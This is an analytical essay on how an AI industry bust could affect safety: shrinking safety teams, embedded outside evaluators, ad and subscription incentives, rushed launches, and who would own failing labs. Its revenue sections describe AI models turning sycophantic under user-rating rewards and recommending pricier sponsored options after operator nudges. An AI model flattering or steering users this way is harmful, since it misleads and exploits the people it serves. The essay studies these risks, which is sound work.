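Suppose a lab with 1,000 staff lays off a fifth of them and safety's share of the staff drops from 5% to 3%. Safety staff then fall from 50 to 24, a 52% cut compared with 20% for the whole lab. If safety had kept its 5% share, the lab would still have 40 safety staff, so ten of the 26 lost jobs come from the company shrinking and 16 from the change in priorities. These shares are assumptions, because no lab publishes audited figures for its safety staff or the compute they use. The split in the table is also an assumption, based on the pattern at Twitter,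 where the most visible work did best.

| Kind of work | Who would notice a cut | Staff before | Staff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range alignment research | Almost nobody, for years | 15 | 3 | −80% |
| Testing before release | Outside evaluators, at the next release | 15 | 7 | −53% |
| Monitoring models in use | Users and the press, within weeks | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Security | Customers and insurers at once, and thieves | 10 | 8 | −20% |

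Security does best because a lab's models are what a buyer or creditor would want, so even an owner who cares only about money has a reason to guard them. Customers can see whether a lab catches fraud on its public service, but not whether it monitors the AI agents that do its own research, so that part of monitoring is more exposed to cuts than the table shows.

If money ran short, an AI lab would probably make its safety testing less thorough before ending it. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an older paper by Filer and Golbe, which found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. That paper's small sample may explain why its result conflicts with Cohn and Wardlaw's own, but they also suggest that a company short of money may cut whatever inspectors don't check. A lab could likewise run every test it has promised and drop the open-ended probing that finds unexpected problems.

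Losing safety staff also reduces the benefit of the delay a bust causes. Suppose that without a bust, AI would reach a critical level in two years and 50 people would work on safety throughout, for a total of 100 person-years. If a spending collapse cut them to 24 for two years, and the number then returned to 50 for the 10 to 14 months of delay that remain after catch-up growth, the total would be 90 to 106 person-years. The extra time would roughly make up for the layoffs. If safety had kept its share of spending, with 40 people during the collapse, the total would be 122 to 138, so whether the collapse increases total safety work depends on how much of its share safety keeps.

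Long-range alignment research does much worse. With 15 people it would have had 30 person-years. With three people for two years and 15 afterwards, it gets 19 to 24, a loss of a fifth to more than a third. People who expect alignment to take many years care most about this research. Sequential experiments would still benefit from the delay if the few remaining researchers kept enough compute to run them.

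In a credit bust, a cash-short lab that made the same cut for one year would do 74 person-years of safety work if catch-up growth erased the whole delay, and 91 if the full four-month delay remained. Rich labs could avoid cutting their safety teams. The economist Xavier Giroud told MIT News that heavily indebted companies could not refinance in the 2007–09 crisis and laid people off, so the cut would come quickly at any lab that had relied on borrowing.

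These totals count only people, but AI models now do a growing share of the labs' research. That makes safety work easier to cut, because a lab can move compute from safety agents to product agents without anyone outside learning of it. Moving researchers means firing or reassigning them, and they can resign in public, as Leike did.

### Whether the 2026 commitments would hold

Labs have recently given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

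These embedded evaluators would probably survive a shortage of cash, because hosting six people costs a lab almost nothing. Safety is easy to cut because nobody sees it happen, and embedded evaluators could see it. METR has already reviewed staffing and compute data at Anthropic, so it could notice if a safety team shrank by half and report it, unless Anthropic redacted the figure.

A bank examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to raise capital or stop a risky practice, but METR can only publish its findings. Publicity puts less pressure on a lab that fears bankruptcy more than embarrassment. If the lab files for bankruptcy, US law lets it drop ongoing contracts with a judge's approval, leaving the other side with a claim for damages. A buyer of the lab's assets could also decline to take those contracts over.

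The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed voluntarily in September, commits them to more on paper but perhaps less in practice. Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The promise to have a safety team doesn't specify its size, so the lab in the example would still have one after losing 26 of its 50 people. The January standards would constrain a company short of cash only if they set an enforceable minimum for staff or compute.

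A lab could instead set money aside while it has plenty, as US nuclear operators must do to dismantle their reactors. A hundred researchers at $1 million each a year would cost $300 million over three years, about 0.3% of what Anthropic raised in November. Compute would cost more. Safety work that used 5% of Anthropic's recent spending on compute would need about $2 billion a year, or $6 billion over three years, about 6% of the sum raised. An independent trust would have to hold the money, because creditors could otherwise claim it in a bankruptcy.

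## Checking what pressure for revenue does to products and releases

A lab that can no longer rely on investors' money has to spend less or earn more. Earning more can harm people even if the lab keeps every safety researcher, because how a company charges affects which answers, features and launch dates are profitable.

### What each source of income encourages

OpenAI already has most of the possible sources of revenue. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, business contracts and usage fees. Agents that shop for people could add commissions from sellers.

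| Source of income | What the company would try to increase | Harm that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Time in the app, and sales that advertisers can trace to an ad | Flattery, dependence, ads based on private conversations |
| Subscriptions | Upgrades and renewals | Attachment to a chatbot that people pay to keep |
| Usage fees | The amount of text the model processes | Padded answers, agents that run for longer than anyone checks |
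| Business contracts | Renewals by the managers who sign them | Harm to people who aren't the customer, such as a client's own customers |
| Agents that buy things | Purchases, especially from sellers who pay a commission | Worse or dearer choices, purchases nobody wanted |

Advertising and subscriptions pull in different directions on how much people use a chatbot. A company's yearly profit from one user is roughly

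m × (a − c) + s

where m is the number of messages, a is the ad income per message, c is the cost of computing a reply and s is the subscription fee. With a flat fee and no ads, every extra message costs c and earns nothing, so the ideal customer resembles a gym member who pays and rarely turns up. With ads, extra messages become profitable once a exceeds c.

Longer conversations probably aren't profitable yet. In August 2026 ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, and the service had more than a billion weekly users, so the ads earned about a dollar per user a year. If a free user sends ten messages a day and each reply costs a tenth of a cent, the replies cost $3.65 a year, nearly four times the ad income. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, which fits this estimate. But if ad income per message doubled every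 year while compute became 1.4× cheaper, longer conversations would become profitable in about 15 months. Cheap chips from failed companies could make that happen sooner.

Subscriptions create a different temptation, to keep offering a model because users are attached to it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users had grown fond of, with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

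Under usage fees, customers pay for each token, a fragment of text, so a company earns more from long answers and from agents that take many steps. Customers notice the bills, which limits the harm. In June 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor switched its $20 plan to a budget based on the models' own prices, then apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges. A lab that sells by the token also earns money from companion apps that run on its model, and the makers of those apps may pursue engagement harder than the lab would under its own name.

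### Advertising and shopping agents in 2026

On 2 December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and postponed ads and agents for health and shopping, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Pressure from rivals can therefore delay a revenue project as well as speed one up. But OpenAI announced its ads only weeks later, on 16 January 2026, and launched them in February.

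ChatGPT advertising has grown quickly since then. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by 21 October, and OpenAI was extending the ads to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at only 20,000. Ad revenue is still small compared with the cost of compute. A billion dollars would pay for about nine days of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. A lab that had to fund itself through advertising would need many more ads, higher prices or more of each user's time.

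Advertising is already changing ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages, then runs an auction among advertisers. In October OpenAI began testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is working on a reply, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that advertisers want proof that the ads work, and that some agencies complained in August that they saw no results. The easiest ways to satisfy advertisers are closer targeting and more prominent placement.

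OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A company could easily break such a promise, because models tend to do what their operator suggests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 leading models and found that, after a mild nudge from the operator, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models and got similar results. It also tested four instructions that a user could add, the best of which, about 30 tokens long, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

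That defence works only if the user thinks to ask, and someone who hands the whole purchase to an agent may never see the alternatives. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts without waiting for instructions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half.

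A commission would make it very tempting to steer users toward more expensive options. At 3%, a company would earn $12 on a $400 flight and $24 on an $800 flight. The $800 ticket costs the traveller $400 more and earns the company an extra $12, as much as ChatGPT's ads earn from an average user in about 12 years.

### How user approval leads to flattery and dependence

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI turns some of this feedback into a reward signal, one of the scores that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise. Before a launch, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and studying their ratings and how much they use it. User approval therefore affects both how OpenAI trains the model and whether it releases it.

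People tend to approve of flattery, and a small change in how much their approval counts can tip a model towards it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.75. If ratings have weight w and accuracy has weight 1 − w, training favours the flattering answer when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.75w > 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w

which is true whenever w is above 0.4. A company that raised the weight from 35% to 45% to win more subscribers would get a flatterer without anyone having decided to build one.

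Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the update, which added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

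OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its automated tests and A/B test looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

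OpenAI was not short of money, so the episode doesn't show how a cash shortage changes such decisions. But even a well-funded company gave user ratings more weight than its testers' doubts, and a lab that needed the subscribers would have had a stronger reason to launch. OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Such a promise would be hardest to keep when a lab needed growth.

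Controlled experiments confirm that users like flattery and that it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people giving advice did. When a Reddit community had voted that someone was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a more candid model, over eight rounds of chat. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were bigger when participants only read about a quarrel. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that people rated the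 flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again. A lab that trains on such ratings is therefore rewarding the flattery that made people less willing to apologise.

These experiments measured people's opinions after a single conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or argumentative chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. After three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate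 test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one.

The evidence for dependence is weaker. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but that may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of designing for warmth and continued use, and that people lean on chatbots when other support is unavailable. A bust that caused layoffs would probably leave more people without other support just as labs were looking for more paying users.

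### The lawsuits over harm to users

Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, but New York and California lead a separate investigation. New York has demanded documents about OpenAI's advertising and how it keeps users engaged, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

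Florida makes the financial argument most directly. According to ArcaMax's summary of the case, the state alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to prolong conversations by agreeing with people, because longer conversations produce more data and more paid subscriptions. The states still have to prove such claims, and the data argument is more convincing than the subscription one, since longer conversations also cost OpenAI money. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) also cites the trial by Fang and colleagues as evidence that heavy use makes people lonelier, but the trial found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness.

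OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young people and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A low average doesn't rule out harm to a small group of heavy users. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day and 5% spent three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes.

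The suits could make engagement optimization unprofitable. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state that its social media harmed children. That equals 18 years of ChatGPT's ad income at the August rate. But the states had sued in 2023, and a threat that takes three years to arrive restrains a solvent lab much more than one that may run out of cash within a year.

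### Releasing before testing is finished

Pressure for revenue can also shorten the time between training a model and selling it. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside testers, who once had months to examine OpenAI's models, now had days. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster. That is a reasonable defence for tests that a machine can run, but the flattering version of GPT-4o passed the automated tests that same month, and it was people who noticed the problem.

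OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and then say publicly that it was making an exception.

These decisions came during a boom, so race pressure explains them better than a shortage of cash does. The accusations that profit was the motive come mostly from lawsuits. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reports that a former New Jersey attorney general's firm filed a private suit in March 2026 accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards. Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings.

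A shortage of cash would add a new pressure to cut testing short. Suppose a lab has $2 billion in the bank and loses $500 million a month, and its next model would bring in an extra $400 million a month after costs. If it launches today, its losses fall to $100 million a month and its money lasts 20 months. If it tests for one more month, it has $1.5 billion left at launch, and its money lasts 16 months in total, four months less. Google would also lose $400 million by delaying a similar model for a month, but its survival would not be at stake.

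A rushed launch matters more when the company can't undo it. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent or attack instructions that a model has given someone. Rushing is therefore most dangerous with agents and with models that could help people build weapons, which are also the most commercially valuable products.

### Why tight money could make products safer

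Business customers pay for work they can check. A bank that uses a model to review contracts loses money if the model flatters its staff or invents a clause, and it can switch to another provider. If a lab earns $12 billion a year from 1,000 such clients, losing one after a serious error costs it an average of $12 million a year. If a free ChatGPT user leaves after getting bad medical advice, OpenAI loses about a dollar a year in ad income, barring a lawsuit.

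Free users may also become too expensive to keep. A lab short of compute could limit its free service or close its video tools, which use far more compute than text does. That would prevent some deepfakes and some late-night conversations with vulnerable people. It would also reduce anonymous misuse, because paying customers usually provide a name and card details. New frontier models are costly to run for millions of people, so a lab with little money may launch fewer of them.

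Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and its pause on general releases fits the argument, although it also had plenty of new capital. A business contract protects the people who pay for it, who may not be the people the AI affects. A landlord who buys an AI to screen tenants wants it to be cheap and fast, and the tenants have no say in whether it is fair. A lab that depends on a few large clients could also loosen its safeguards to keep one of them.

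| Case | Lab that lives on business contracts | Lab that lives on advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price fall | Little change, because clients keep their budgets | Slightly more ads, to show shareholders growth |
| Credit bust | Loses clients that are startups themselves, and may loosen safeguards for the biggest that remain | More ads, more training on user approval, faster launches |
| Spending collapse | Clients drop experiments and keep the tools that work | Advertisers cut back too, while cheap chips make long conversations profitable |

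A credit bust would probably do the most harm through products, because a struggling lab would need money within months and advertisers would still have money to spend. In a spending collapse, the outcome depends more on what happens to free services. Everyday harm could fall if labs shrink them, but if idle chips make them nearly free to run, a company has a strong incentive to keep people talking.

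The two kinds of lab could also become more alike. A lab that lost a third of its business clients would find it quicker to put ads in its chatbot than to win the clients back. OpenAI's ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after its first ad.

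## Working out who would own the surviving AI labs

A lab that can neither cut its costs nor raise its income fast enough ends up with a new owner. The effect on safety depends on which labs could run out of cash, who could afford them and get permission to buy them, which of a lab's promises would still bind its buyer, and how the buyer's safety record compares with the lab's.

### Who could rescue whom

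| Lab | Main sources of money | Share-price fall | Credit bust | Spending collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors, customers | Raises money at a lower price | Sale to Microsoft or another large investor | Government support, or sale in parts |
| Anthropic | Business customers, stock market listing, credit from suppliers | No rescue needed | Probably none needed | Suppliers swap debt for shares |
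| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | Same owner | Same owner, which may also be a bidder | Same owner, smaller budget |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's advertising profits | Same owner | Same owner | Same owner, smaller budget |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX and its shareholders | Same owner | Elon Musk or SpaceX's investors | Deep cuts, or sale to a sovereign fund |

OpenAI is the lab most likely to need a rescue. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), and a credit bust could prevent the listing. Investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion early in the year, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. If that value fell by 80%, the company would still cost $168 billion, more than twice the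 $69 billion that Microsoft paid for the games company Activision Blizzard. Only a hyperscaler, Nvidia or a group of state investment funds, such as those of Abu Dhabi and Qatar, could afford that.

Competition law would make it harder to sell a failing lab to its strongest rivals. US courts can allow an otherwise illegal merger if the target is failing, but the companies have to show that no available buyer would harm competition less. Google would therefore struggle to buy OpenAI if Microsoft, which owned about 27% after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, also wanted it. A foreign state fund would face a national security review, so it would more easily get a minority stake than control. Musk is another possible bidder. He offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI in February 2025, but its board refused.

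A spending collapse would leave few private buyers for the labs. OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025, then backed away from the idea after an outcry. The Open Markets Institute argues against any such bailout.

Anthropic looks much safer, but a spending collapse could put it in trouble too. It expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It already had $131 billion on hand, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, more than three times those two sums combined. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be $80 billion a year, compared with the $67 billion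 a year implied by third-quarter revenue.

A struggling lab's suppliers would probably step in first, because they are already its lenders and shareholders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a deal in which the chip company Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for equipment. Interest of 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during a contractually defined "Breach Period", is added to the debt each quarter. After three years, $10 billion of notes would grow to $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one.

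Other support is less dependable. According to Zinner, Google had only $10 billion of promised financing left to provide after the listing. Google's contract with Anthropic lets it tie funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose the money just when it loses customers. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, though Anthropic could presumably agree to lift the cap in a crisis. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and several of the prices at which financing converts into shares, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the company its suppliers would own after a bad year.

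A buyer can also get a lab's staff and models without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a well-funded lab that was struggling to find a business model, and paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI now are. That status did not stop the deal, because Inflection kept its charter while the people who had been building its models went to work for Microsoft.

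### What the control arrangements protect

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is one, and its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may reject the highest bid for the sake of that purpose, but they don't have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so a member of the public who thought a sale was dangerous couldn't use it to block the sale.

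Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the listing, describes two special shares the company added. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elect most of the directors. The other gives the seven founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A merger needs approval from the board and then the shareholders, so a hostile bidder who bought every public share would still fail at both stages.

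A friendly sale is easier. The Trust has no vote on a merger and influences the decision through the directors it picked. The founders elect three of the seven directors. For one of the Trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The founders' three seats and that one make a majority, so Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

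I doubt employees would be a reliable check in a crisis, when much of their wealth would depend on a sale going through. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned as CEO within five days.

The Trust may have weaknesses that outsiders can't see. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of investors remove it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous author loops found no such power in the pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. The same charter required Anthropic to warn the Trust before transferring a majority of its shares or a sufficiently capable model. This warning would at least give the trustees time to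 act through their directors.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's board through a special class of share. Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep this control even if it sold its whole 26% stake. The Foundation still has a financial reason to welcome a high bid, since the stake was worth about $218 billion at the early 2026 valuation. To get the restructuring past the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI made them promises about safety, including that a Foundation committee could halt the release of a model. State officials can enforce those promises without owning shares, a protection that Anthropic lacks.

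Meta and SpaceX have no comparable guardian. Mark Zuckerberg and Musk control them through shares with extra votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this model with Anthropic's. Such shares block a takeover, but they leave decisions to the founder, whether his judgement is good or bad. Musk's xAI was a public benefit corporation until it quietly gave up the status in 2024.

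Selling new shares to raise money changes little in any of these arrangements. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders' 50.1% at Anthropic stays fixed however much stock the company issues. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares with no vote. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and on recent share counts the company would have to increase its number of shares by roughly half before he lost his majority. The danger is that an investor who is a lab's only remaining source of money can demand, as a condition of a rescue, that the founders or trustees give up their special shares, and they may agree.

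These governance arrangements are all weakest in bankruptcy. Creditors come before shareholders, and if there isn't enough to repay them, a court can approve a plan that cancels every share, including those that carry only votes. It can also approve a sale of the models, contracts and equipment to a buyer that doesn't adopt the charter. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic's directors would have to follow its public-benefit provisions even if the Trust's share passed to someone with other aims. That helps if the company survives, but the provisions wouldn't bind another company that only bought its models.

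The trustees and the Foundation have the most power while the lab still has cash. They can choose directors who will open talks early, turn down a careless buyer and accept a lower price from a careful one, but six months later creditors may be choosing the buyer.

### How the likely buyers score on safety

The best-known comparison of AI companies on safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, publishes twice a year. An independent panel grades nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel uses public documents and information the companies give the institute. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0, and averages them.

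In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). SpaceXAI, still listed as xAI, scored 0.65 (F), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Meta came fourth. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point, so small gaps between companies mean very little, but the gap between the top three and SpaceXAI is large enough to take seriously.

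The index leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Broadcom and all sovereign funds, which are most of the plausible buyers in a forced sale. The scores also reward disclosure, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little would do badly. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The panel judges what companies promise and report, and a new owner could change those promises.

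### Patient parents and interfering ones

DeepMind's history since Google bought it in 2014 shows that a rich parent can both protect a lab's research and limit its independence. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years, and DeepMind's 2019 accounts show that Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. A lab that depended on regular funding rounds could hardly have spent that long on science with no product in sight. But DeepMind also spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 Google ended the talks without granting one. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, although DeepMind's founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the sale.

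Ownership does not explain all of that. The full report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have no parent company, also abandoned their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

Apart from Inflection, the closest thing to a recent rescue is less encouraging. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, when xAI was burning about $1 billion a month. xAI ranked fourth in the December 2025 index, with a score of 1.17, and had fallen to seventh by the summer. The new money didn't make xAI more cautious, though one case proves little, particularly since Musk ran both companies before and after.

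But Anthropic, the lab with the best score, is also among those best placed to survive, partly because it has business revenue and would gain customers and researchers if a credit bust crippled OpenAI. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its trustees in October included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's decision a month later to delay a training run is some evidence against the first complaint.

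The index scores allow a rough estimate of the effect of a credit bust that forces OpenAI to sell. If a lab's practices move to its buyer's level, a buyer like Google would lower OpenAI's score by 0.27 points, and SpaceX would lower it by 1.63. With a 60% chance of a buyer like Google, a 10% chance of SpaceX, and a 30% chance of a passive investor who changes nothing, the expected loss is about 0.33 points, half of it from SpaceX. If half of OpenAI's business moved to Anthropic during the crisis, that half would gain 0.38 points. Combined with the expected loss on the other half, the net gain would be about 0.03 points.

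I wouldn't trust that figure to show whether the effect would be good or bad, since the probabilities are guesses and most of the likely buyers have no score. It does suggest that in a credit bust, who buys a lab matters more than whether it is sold. A spending collapse looks worse, because if Anthropic had to sell to Google, it would lose 0.65 on the same scale and no safer lab would be left to pick up its customers. A fall in share prices would change very little because it wouldn't force a sale.

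### From a forced sale to a safety framework

Suppose a lab with OpenAI's structure has $20 billion in cash and owes $60 billion for compute over the next year. A sovereign fund offers $40 billion for a minority stake with no say over releases. A cloud company offers $150 billion for the models, the contracts and the right to hire the staff. If the board acts now, it can accept the fund's offer, which covers the $40 billion shortfall. If it waits and the fund withdraws, the lab files for bankruptcy, and its creditors push for the cloud company's offer.

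The lab's safety framework is a published policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises management, which makes the decision. The Foundation's committee can overrule a decision to release.

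The day after the sale, the policy's text is unchanged, but the managers who apply it work for the cloud company. The committee still oversees the old lab, which no longer has any models. It has no power over the buyer, which never agreed to its oversight.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that buys a lab could therefore merge the lab's policy into its own within a month. Breaking the published policy carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than two hours' income from a model that earns $400 million a month.

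I expect the written thresholds to last a while, because a large cloud company's lawyers would worry about the attention that deleting them would attract. The right of someone outside management to stop a release would disappear immediately. Some weakening after the sale would have happened anyway. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. None of them had been through a forced sale.

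The board could ask the buyer to keep the committee as a condition of the deal, but the buyer could still get around it. In Fried and Reiter's main example, Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that would guard the company's social mission. In 2021 that board backed an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local firm, which kept selling there. Fried and Reiter conclude that the independent board hurt investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. A cloud company whose safety committee blocked a release could likewise license the model to a partner that the committee doesn't oversee.

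## Judging whether computing power would be easier to govern

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or restricting the chips and data centers it needs. Chips are the part of the AI industry that governments can watch most easily, and in a bust they would go to whoever bought the failed labs and data centers. Compute governance would become easier if a few large companies got the chips, and harder if nobody could identify the buyers.

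### Why regulators watch chips

An algorithm fits on a memory stick, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best ones, so a government that wants to count these chips can start with very few firms.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a US–Chinese treaty based on this fact. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

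No law goes nearly that far, but weaker versions of the same tools exist. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify regulators of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

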